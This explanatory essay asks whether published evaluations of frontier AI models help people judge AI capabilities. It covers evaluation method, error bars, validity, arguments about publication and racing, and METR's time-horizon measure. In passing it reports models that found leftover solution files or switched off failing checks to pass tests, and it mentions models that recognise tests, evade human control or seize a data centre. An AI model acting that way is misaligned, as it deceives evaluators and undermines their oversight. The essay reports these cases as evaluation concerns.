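# Do evaluations of frontier AI models make the public and researchers better judges of AI capabilities?

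## What do evaluations of frontier models measure, and what counts as judging capabilities better?

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tests what the model can do by giving it tasks under stated conditions, then grading and reporting the results. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, go through many evaluations around their release. The companies that build them run some, independent evaluators and academic groups run others, and several governments have set up institutes to run them. Many of the results are published. One argument for publishing them is that repeated testing gives everybody, whatever they expected of AI beforehand, a shared and increasingly accurate picture of it. Testing that argument requires knowing what a published score measures and what would make one person's picture of AI better than another's.

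People use the word "evaluation" in different ways. In a 2025 call for proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used it to mean the complete process, including test conditions, grading and reporting. Others use it to mean only the set of tasks, which most researchers call a benchmark if the tasks are fixed and come with a scoring rule. The wider sense is more useful here because many of the problems that can affect a score arise outside the tasks.

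### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a new model repairs faults in software that other people wrote. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, advises evaluators to state their purpose first and then define precisely what they will measure. The evaluator decides that a repair counts if the program then passes a set of automatic checks. This definition leaves out faults that no automatic check can detect, as well as whether a human colleague could read the new code. The guide warns that the wish to grade by machine pulls evaluators towards abilities that a machine can grade.

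The harness is the software around the model during the test. A language model by itself only produces text. The harness lets it open files, run commands and keep notes, and limits how long it can work.

The evaluator then tries to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, by rewording instructions, changing how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and fixing misunderstandings about the format. Anyone who tunes these settings on the same tasks that produce the final score will inflate the score, and the guide calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests using a handful of tasks for first experiments, using 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the end. These percentages are a rule of thumb, but they help explain why good tests take so much work to build, since an evaluator who wants 50 unseen tasks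 at the end needs to collect around 200.

Software can be graded by checks that run automatically. For essays or research plans, a second language model often does the grading against a written scheme, and someone has to compare its marks with human marks on a sample. The meaning of "solved" also depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries 83% of the time. The evaluator has to read the logs as well, because models have found solution files left in the test environment or switched off failing checks, and a grader that looks only at the final result will record a pass.

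Finally, the evaluator reports that the model solved 30 of the 50 tasks, or 60%. A useful report also gives the model version, the harness, the settings, the number of attempts and the margin of error. Without these, nobody can tell whether a score of 70% next month comes from a better model or a better harness.

### Performance, capability and effect

The 60% measures performance, which is what this model did on these tasks with this harness and this budget. Capability is what the model could do under suitable conditions, and evaluators have to infer it. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because it might have succeeded with other instructions or more working time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds that tests often use different prompts, harnesses and computing budgets from the products people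 use, so a model can do better or worse in a test than in a product.

Measuring the model's effect in the world takes a further step. Whether it saves a software company time depends on how long staff spend checking its repairs and whether faults were holding the company up. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the same distinction for dangerous uses. A test can show that a model gives correct information about a pathogen, but it takes a different kind of study to show that the information helps a malicious person who also has a search engine. NIST, the US standards agency, addresses the two problems in separate drafts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers running and reporting benchmarks, and *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers effects in actual use.

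Evaluators have five main kinds of instrument, and they sit at different distances from the world:

- An automatically graded benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model. It is cheap to repeat and makes comparison easy.
- A task suite with human completion times adds a record of how long skilled people need for each task, so that evaluators can express a result as a length of human work (the "time horizon").
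- In expert probing, specialists question a model freely or try to break its safeguards. They can find things nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but two experts will rarely run the same test.
- An uplift study is an experiment in which some people do a task with AI and others do it without. The result concerns people's success, so it also depends on their skill and on what other help they have.
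- Measurement of real use draws on records of what people do with a model after release, and what comes of it. It is closest to the effect of interest, and the hardest to interpret, since nobody controls who uses the model or for what.

### Sampling error

Thirty out of 50 is 60%, but another 50 faults of the same sort would probably have given another figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a very large pool of similar tasks, and asks how far the observed score is likely to lie from the score on the whole pool. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error is

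$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share solved and $n$ the number of tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. If evaluators repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the pool score. With 30 of 50 solved, the margin is 13.6 points, and the interval runs from about 46% to 74%. With 300 of 500 solved the margin is 4.3 points. Ten times as many tasks make the result only about three times as precise.

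Comparisons between models are more uncertain. If a second model solves 35 of the same 50 tasks, it leads by 10 points, but the margin of error on that difference is nearly 19 points when the two results are treated as independent. Miller advises comparing the models task by task, since tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, this reduces the margin to about 13 points, which is still larger than the lead.

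The simple formula also fails when tests are small. If a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the model were certain to solve every similar task. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores and found that, at 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for 20 out of 20 runs from about 84% to 100%. This problem matters more now that tests are harder, because difficult tasks need expensive experts and so come in small numbers. CUAD, a benchmark of 510 legal contracts, cost an estimated $2 million to label.

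Treating related questions as independent also makes a score look more precise than it is. If ten questions concern one passage, a model that misreads the passage may miss all ten, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions would. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks between 2018 and 2024, and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of them. Without these, readers may mistake chance differences between models for real ones. The paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library for such statistics, re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

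Even a correct confidence interval covers only random variation in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions, and the interval is wider for the second. Neither interval accounts for wrong answer keys, a weak harness, tasks the model met during training, a model that behaves differently because it recognises a test, or tasks unlike any work people do. A test with 5,000 tasks will produce a very narrow interval even if the tasks are so badly chosen that the score is useless.

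### Construct validity and predictive validity

Psychologists, who also test for things they cannot see directly, judge tests partly by their construct validity and predictive validity. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and predictive validity is how well its scores predict results outside the test.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses the example of a model that solves most problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. This result supports the claim that the model can solve olympiad problems. It does not by itself show that the model reasons about mathematics as well as an expert, because expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking, which the contest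 was not built to measure. The result gives even less support to a claim about reasoning in general. We can generalise more safely from a human contestant's medal because we know roughly which other abilities go with it in people, but we still have to find out which abilities go with a high score in a model.

Predictive validity is a separate question about the same score, namely whether it predicts how well the model will check a business's accounts. One could find out by comparing olympiad scores with accounting results across many models. The scores might predict the results quite well even if olympiad problems were a poor measure of "reasoning", because better training improves both. They might also predict poorly for mundane reasons. For example, Bean and colleagues point out that problems from an exam without calculators have numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success on them would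 not predict success with awkward numbers.

The same problem arises with GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts with doctorates answer correctly about 65% of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues judged that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer such questions. They judged that a claim about specialised science in general needs more evidence, and that a claim about general reasoning is mostly unsupported.

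In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and tested statistically whether benchmarks with the same label rank models alike and benchmarks with different labels rank them differently. For abilities, the labels made little difference. Tests of "knowledge" and tests of "reasoning" often agreed with each other as closely as tests of reasoning agreed among themselves. The tests may fail to separate the two abilities, or the two abilities may rise together as models improve. The researchers acknowledge that they did not remove the influence of such a general factor. The result therefore gives little reason to doubt either kind of test as a rough gauge of overall ability, but strong reason not to treat a "reasoning" score as evidence about reasoning in particular.

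BBQ, a test of social bias, is a clearer example of failure. One question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A prejudiced model may choose the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, the order was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests.

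There is less evidence on predictive validity. Under 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, describes the link between academic scores and practical usefulness as still largely unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

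### Three criteria for better judgement

Evaluations make people better judges of AI capabilities only if those who see the scores end up with better beliefs about what the models can do. There are three ways to check this.

The first criterion is more accurate beliefs about present systems. Researchers can test this by asking people how often current models succeed at a task under stated conditions and comparing their answers with the measured rate. If the question leaves out the conditions, two people may give different answers that are each correct for the conditions they have in mind.

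The second is better-calibrated forecasts. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Good forecasters also give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that don't. Someone who answers 50% to every question, in a set where half the events occur, is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

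The third criterion is closer agreement between people who began with different views. It matters because, as Open Philanthropy noted, disputes about the risks of AI often rest on disputes about what AI will be able to do. It is also the least reliable of the three criteria. Suppose Anna thinks a model can handle 20% of the software faults at her company, Ben thinks 80%, and the true figure is 30%. After reading that the model scored 60% on a well-known benchmark, Anna changes her estimate to 55% and Ben changes his to 65%. Their disagreement has shrunk from 60 points to 10, but their average error is still 30 points, and Anna's error has grown from 10 points to 25. If the true figure were 25%, their average error would have grown too. Any flaw in a widely read test has this kind of effect, because it biases all its readers in the same direction. Closer agreement is therefore encouraging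 only when separate evidence shows that accuracy or forecasting has also improved.

Each criterion must also specify whose judgement it applies to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists public bodies, researchers, outside evaluators, developers and policymakers among those who have to interpret results. Four groups differ in what they see of an evaluation and how they use it. People inside the companies see unpublished scores and the logs behind them. Outside researchers can rerun public tests and debate methods, as far as their access allows. Officials must turn results into decisions, sometimes under laws that refer to those results; Salaudeen and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance in classifying the risk of models. The public mostly sees a single number in a headline, which it can compare with its own experience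 of chatbots. The same score can improve one group's judgement and mislead another, depending on how much of the procedure behind it each group can see.

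## Why would publishing repeated evaluations help people judge AI?

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who headed the Alignment Research Center at the time, made a detailed case for publishing evaluation results. The center's evaluations team, which later became the independent non-profit METR, tested how well language models worked as agents, carrying out a long series of steps on their own. Around the same time, the team published a description of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, two leading models of the day, but left out the transcripts and the details of the harnesses. Some people who worried about AI risk thought that publishing such results would speed up AI development, but Christiano thought the team should eventually publish considerably more.

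### From test results to lower risk

He argues first that a company that underestimates its model will take too few precautions. For example, how much it should spend on protecting the model from theft depends on how much harm a thief could do with it, so underestimating the model's abilities leads to weak security. Even a company that is trying to be careful will rely on safeguards that don't work if its staff wrongly believe that the model can't tell a test from real use, or can't find a way around human control.

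Christiano expected dangerous capabilities to be a major reason for governments to act. A dramatic incident, such as an AI system taking over a data centre, could alert officials, but without one they have to rely on information about what models can do. He thought this information would matter more to policy than to investment or to researchers' interest in the field.

People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can and can't do, so they learn less from a written result than an official or a scientist in another field does. If Christiano is right about this, publication narrows the gap in understanding between insiders and outsiders, and it has the least effect on the people pushing hardest for faster progress.

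Finally, clear results leave people with fewer positions they can defend. While nobody knows what models can do, someone who wants to justify a reckless policy can pick whichever defensible position is convenient. Christiano expected all these effects to be largest over the following few years, when he thought most of the risk came from surprise. After that, he expected dangerous capabilities to become increasingly clear anyway.

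He guessed that realistic gains in understanding could cut risk, mainly the risk that AI systems take control away from people, by "tens of percent". He also estimated that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the resulting acceleration, but called this a wild guess. He couldn't be more exact partly because increases in understanding are hard to measure.

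That difficulty matters because both figures depend on the assumption that published results produce understanding. If they produce only a tenth as much understanding as Christiano had in mind but speed up AI development as much as he expected, the ratio of benefit to harm falls from between 5 and 10 to between 0.5 and 1, and publication does at least as much harm as good. His conclusion therefore depends on whether evaluations make people better judges of AI, and he gave reasons to think they do but no measurements.

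### Why the tests have to be repeated

Much of Christiano's argument would apply to a single thorough assessment. The case for repeating it is that assessments go out of date quickly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits. Until about a decade earlier, it was easy to name things that most people did without effort and computers did badly. Karnofsky traced what happened to three of them.

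| Ability | Test | Early results | AI passes human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in pictures | ImageNet challenge (2010) | Best system wrong on 28.2% of images; two human annotators wrong on 5.1% and 12% | 2015 |
| Transcribing telephone calls | Switchboard Hub 5'00 (2000) | AI error rates above 15% as late as 2011; 5–6% for people | 2017 |
| Resolving ambiguous sentences | Winograd schemas (2010–11), then WinoGrande (2019) | Best entrants in a 2016 contest barely beat chance; people scored about 90% | 2022 |

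The third case shows how repeated testing can correct an exaggerated impression of success. A Winograd schema is a question such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so word order alone shouldn't give it away. By 2019 AI systems had reached 90% on these questions, but researchers suspected that the systems were exploiting accidental patterns in the wording. The researchers built a harder set, WinoGrande, and removed the questions that certain kinds of simple pattern-matching could solve. People scored 94% on it, and the best systems scored between 59% and 74%. The correction lasted about three years, until a language model scored 96.1% in 2022.

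Karnofsky accepts that some of these milestones may partly reflect flaws in the tests or systems tuned to one test. He doubts that measurement problems explain the whole change, because practical uses of AI grew quickly over the same period. The comparison has also become more demanding, since many newer benchmarks compare general-purpose systems with experts, while older ones compared specialised systems with ordinary people.

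This means that an AI system might soon do almost anything a person can do, so policymakers have to think about risks that nobody can observe yet, such as automated cyberattacks or the spread of expertise in biological weapons. If they wait until researchers understand a risk thoroughly, they may act too late.

AI is progressing so quickly that any list of things it can't do soon becomes wrong, so somebody has to keep testing. But Karnofsky also observes that it now seems difficult to create a durable benchmark. Evaluators therefore have to keep replacing their tests, and then they can't directly compare this year's scores with last year's.

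### Five premises

Together, these arguments support publishing repeated evaluations only if five things are true, at least roughly. Evidence could count against any of them.

1. Results are comparable over time, even though harnesses and tasks change.
2. Results tell us something about the world outside the test, both about useful work and about harm.
3. Results reach people, with enough detail for them to judge how far to trust the scores.
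4. People read the results correctly. Someone who learns that a model solved 60% of a set of software faults, and concludes that it can do 60% of a programmer's job, has received the result and misunderstood it.
5. People's beliefs improve. They could read a result correctly and still go on believing what they believed before, or change their minds about the present without forecasting any better.

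Each of Christiano's steps requires these premises to hold for different people. Better precautions depend on company staff, who can already see their own unpublished results, so publication adds least there. Better policy requires a fairly small number of officials and advisers to understand the evidence. Making reckless positions harder to defend requires results to reach a wide audience, because a false claim about AI is only embarrassing if the people who hear it know better. If officials read the scores well but the public misread all of them, the step about policy would still hold, but the step about reckless positions would fail.

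Even organisations that support evaluations have doubted that they are ready for this purpose. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for funding to build benchmarks for AI agents, but in its 2025 follow-up call it wrote that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

### Whether publication speeds up AI development

Evaluation results that inform officials also inform investors. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who built one of the tasks in METR's test suite, raises this objection to METR's best-known result, a chart of the time horizons of successive models. The author thinks the chart is more useful to AI companies, their investors and their suppliers than to the public, because many people already use AI every day and have a fair idea of what it can do, even if that idea is some six months out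 of date. The author is now "less proud" of having worked on such evaluations.

In *2026: This is AGI*, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia told company founders that agents' performance on long tasks was the "one exponential curve to bet on". They cited METR's finding that the length of tasks agents could complete doubled about every seven months. Extending that curve, they predicted that by 2028 agents would reliably do tasks that take an expert a full day, and by 2037 tasks that take an expert a century.

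This shows that investors read the chart and use it to make their case, but not that it led them to invest more, since a firm already committed to AI would probably have found another argument. The essay offers no direct evidence that the chart increased investment, and infers the effect from venture capitalists' tendency to follow one another. It also concedes that governments do seem to learn from such evidence, which is the step in Christiano's argument that depends least on the general public.

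Christiano had two replies to the investment objection. One was that many people were already trying to scale up AI as fast as they could, and were short of computing power and trained researchers. Extra enthusiasm would therefore add less to the pace of scaling, while clear evidence would have more effect on policy.

His other reply concerned timing. Suppose that publishing results brings AI progress forward by one day. Some of that day comes back later, because developers use up easy improvements that they would otherwise have made when they had more money. Time is also worth more later, in his view, because more people will then be working on safety and can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. If $r$ is the share of the day that comes back, and $v$ is the value of a later day relative to a day now, the net effect, counted in days at today's value, is

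$$rv - 1$$

Christiano guessed that $r$ was 0.5 for work on agents, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He guessed that $v$ was about 2, and much more in many cases. With $r = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, the gain and the loss cancel out. If only a tenth of the day is regained, a later day has to be worth ten times as much as a day now to make up the loss.

The weak point is $r$. Christiano noted that if every kind of progress came a day earlier, none of the time would come back. He expected progress in areas with little investment to give back the most time, and in 2023 agents looked like such an area. By January 2026, Sequoia described AI laboratories training models to work for longer and many newer companies building harnesses for them. Agents are no longer neglected, so his reply is weaker now than when he made it.

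He also argued that progress in agents might be good for safety, because they worked through steps that people could read and check. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He expected developers to train agents on whole tasks in ways that would make their work harder to check. Habryka still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, as the case for public understanding doesn't depend on agents being safe.

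*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* adds a subtler version of the objection, based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, said in 2000 that the law had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. On this view, METR's curve likewise helps cause the progress it predicts.

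A reader replying to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* pointed out that METR published the chart in March 2025, after the models that formed the original trend were released. The chart therefore didn't create the trend, but it could still have affected later models. The reader also argued that progress follows from scale, regardless of what people believe. That is less convincing, because companies decide how much computing power to buy based on what they and their investors expect to gain from it.

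A METR researcher, speaking personally, has suggested that if the effect on investment were large, companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and company plans would name a time horizon to reach by a given quarter. The researcher took the absence of these signs as evidence that investment wasn't the main effect. These signs are sensible to look for, although outsiders can't see most company plans.

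### A survey of people who work on AI risk

Before Open Philanthropy launched its 2023 calls for research on AI capabilities, Ajeya Cotra, a senior member of its staff, asked other people whether it should. She believed the work would speed up AI somewhat but that the benefits would outweigh this. But she worried about the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several people can act alone, so the most optimistic may go ahead even though most of the others rightly think the action harmful.

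*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* reports answers from 30 of the 47 people contacted, all relatively senior and with several years of full-time work on existential risk from AI. Of the 30, 25 were positive or leaned positive about the plan, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Their first reactions were more divided, with 16 liking the plan at once and 11 feeling torn.

Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, 25 of the 47 people invited would still have been in favour. A bigger problem is that Cotra chose the 47 herself, and although she tried to include different schools of thought, they all already worked on AI risk. Her invitation began by saying she wanted to launch the project and explained why she expected it to do more good than harm. The answers weren't anonymous, and she had influence over funding in the respondents' field. She also disclosed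 that she was married to Christiano, so her view and his aren't fully independent. The survey is fair evidence that she wasn't acting against the wishes of most of her colleagues, but it does little to show that publishing evaluations reduces risk.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered "no idea" and thought that evaluations might give a false sense of security by failing to measure what matters. If so, publishing them would lead people to underestimate AI, which is the error Christiano wanted evaluations to correct.

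### Scores as targets

A published score also gives companies something to compete over, which can spoil the test if they train models on similar tasks. Some critics worry more that this training would make models better at the work being tested, and would rather companies competed over almost anything else. METR's tasks test how well models work alone for a long time, often on software, and a model that is good at this could also help to build its successors.

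One possible solution is to publish less about each model. After ARC Evals (now METR) described its first tests, one researcher proposed that it report only the best result on each task across all the models. Readers would learn what AI could do, but no company could claim first place. ARC Evals had done something similar by reporting how many of the agents it tested completed each task. METR has since left company colours off its chart and decided against a leaderboard. However, readers who don't know which model achieved a result can't check it against their own experience of that model, or tell whether a particular company is being careless.

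An employee of an AI company replied that outsiders exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmarks, since ordinary users don't choose products by them. The employee added that the companies have their own reasons, unrelated to METR's benchmark, for wanting models that can do long tasks. This is plausible, but the employee has an interest in the answer.

### When rivals can see each other's results

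Publication also tells competitors where they stand. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state $i$ starts with a research capability $x_i$ and chooses a level of safety $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is $k_i = x_i - s_i$. Its chance of beating its rival $j$ is

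$$P_i = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with probability $s_i$ and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with 0. If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and its rival gets $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is the enmity between them.

The most important quantity is $m$, the decisiveness of the race, which sets how much a small lead in performance raises a rival's chance of winning. Suppose two rivals are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, which adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster if it wins. When $m = 2$, its chance of winning rises from 50% to only 55%. When $m = 20$, the chance rises to 88%, so the incentive to cut safety is much stronger.

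Emery-Xu and colleagues compared a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little to gain from taking risks and the one ahead can be careful. But states that find they are close cut back on safety. In the paper's example, with enmity at 0.9, secrecy is more dangerous when $m$ is below about 6, and openness is more dangerous above that. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, a leader who is ahead by 0.09 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.9 would allow complete safety.

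The model also includes a race in which neither state knows even its own capability. That race is never more dangerous than the one in which each state knows only its own. If the same holds for AI companies, testing models and keeping the results secret doesn't make a race safer, but publishing them may, as long as the race isn't too decisive.

The paper illustrates both effects with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race of the same years, Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they hadn't built. The United States believed it was far behind and built up quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The second case suggests that independent testing can help by exposing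 a rival's false boasts. But because the cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, they can't test it.

In their summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and they warn against relying too heavily on any single model. Their model includes only the two racers. It leaves out the public, regulators and outside researchers, through whom Christiano expected much of the benefit of publication to come. We can use it to study how competitors might react to published results, but not whether that reaction would outweigh the benefits of better policy.

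Nobody can measure decisiveness ($m$) for AI, but according to the paper it tends to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one and developers know how to turn resources into progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and governments were much surer of what their money would buy. A long series of published evaluations could similarly make AI companies surer of what their investment will achieve. Besides seeing who is ahead, every competitor could learn from a smooth upward trend that more investment reliably produces better models. If this makes them see the race as more decisive, the paper's model predicts that they will spend less on safety.

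## How are separate test results combined into one measure of progress?

Because evaluators keep replacing their tests, the scores on any one test cover at most a few years of progress. Researchers have tried to get a longer record by putting the results of many tests on a common scale. One such scale, METR's time horizon, is measured in human working time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score.

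### From human working times to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. Finding a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes just under an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

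These times come from over 800 timed attempts by skilled people, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those lengths themselves.

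Each model then attempted each task about eight times, in a harness that let it run commands and write code. METR now uses six attempts, according to its page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, success means reaching a threshold based on what people achieved.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. With logarithms to base 2, it is

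$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task in human time, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The logarithm makes every doubling count the same, so going from 10 minutes to 20 is as big a step as going from four hours to eight.

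Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Its predicted success rate is 65% on two-hour tasks and 35% on eight-hour tasks. To find the 80% horizon, we need the number of doublings $d$ below 4 hours at which $p$ reaches 0.8:

$$0.6\,d = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39, \qquad d \approx 2.3$$

Dividing 240 minutes by $2^{2.3}$ gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes, or a fifth of the 50% horizon. This ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

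On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and its o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Across the leading models in between, the horizon doubled about every seven months. The researchers trust this trend more than any single model's horizon, because if METR had chosen tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon would be too long but the rate of growth would hardly change.

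A time horizon is largely a model's success rate converted into a task length. For example, a suite might have tasks spread evenly over ten doublings in length, from one minute to 17 hours. If a model solves every task up to some length and none longer, solving 80% of the tasks gives it a horizon of about 4.3 hours, and solving 90% gives it about 8.5 hours. Because ten more percentage points double the horizon, a handful of tasks can change the result substantially once a model solves most of the suite. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

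### What a time horizon doesn't mean

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, explained that a four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person four hours. He said the most common misunderstanding is that a model with that horizon can work without supervision for four hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each work on one at the same time.

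The 50% success rate is also easy to misread, because it is an average across tasks and a model's chance of success can vary widely between them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users could rely on it for the first third if they knew which tasks those were, but otherwise they would have to check everything.

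Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. That would be roughly two and a half to six minutes for a model with a four-hour horizon in software. In some sets of tasks, length may not be a good guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict whether a model would succeed, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

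Kwa also warns that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean we can hand over all shorter tasks to AI. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. The formula gives a 99% horizon of about 70 seconds for the model in the example above, but that figure would mean very little. He estimates that measuring it properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with almost no faulty ones, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken.

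Even the 80% horizon isn't a fully separate measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. A model that improves on the hardest tasks can get a flatter curve, and so a shorter calculated 80% horizon, without getting worse at anything. A model whose horizon doubles also doesn't necessarily need half as much supervision, because it may need help half as often but have more complicated failures that take people longer to sort out.

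### Objections to the tasks and the human times

Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, published by the AI news site Transformer, argues that the graph has much more fundamental problems than being misread. METR did not comment to Transformer before publication, but METR's paper, its published answers to common questions and Kwa's note address most of his points.

One of Witkin's objections is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program grades all of them, few penalize a single mistake, and none requires working with or against anyone else. METR agrees, and tried to measure the effect. Its staff scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as scarce resources or a situation that changes while the model is working. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would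 predict.

Witkin points out that no model solved more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues reply that models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025, so Witkin's 30% ceiling can't apply to the shorter messy tasks in their current data. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but only within the range of messiness they tested. None of their tasks scored above 8, and they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

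Witkin's more serious objection concerns the people who supplied the times. He calculates that each task from HCAST, which provides most of the suite apart from the very short tasks, had about three successful attempts. METR recruited the testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50–100 an hour plus bonuses. He argues that hourly pay rewards slow work, since only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed. Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite incentive, to guess quickly or give up on difficult tasks and move on to others where testers expected to earn more. Since METR counts only successful attempts, the recorded times for hard tasks may come from the people who found them easiest, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are.

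It's therefore hard to say which way the pay scheme biased the times, but METR's comparison of outside testers with its own staff gives clearer evidence. METR gave the testers several real problems from its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a tester 81. The models' success rates matched the predictions based on the testers' times, but not those based on the maintainers' times. METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, and accepts that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. Anyone who reads a time horizon as hours of an experienced employee's work will overestimate what the model can do.

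If all the human times were ten times too long, every horizon would shrink by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach any given horizon about two years later than the chart shows, but the growth rate would stay the same.

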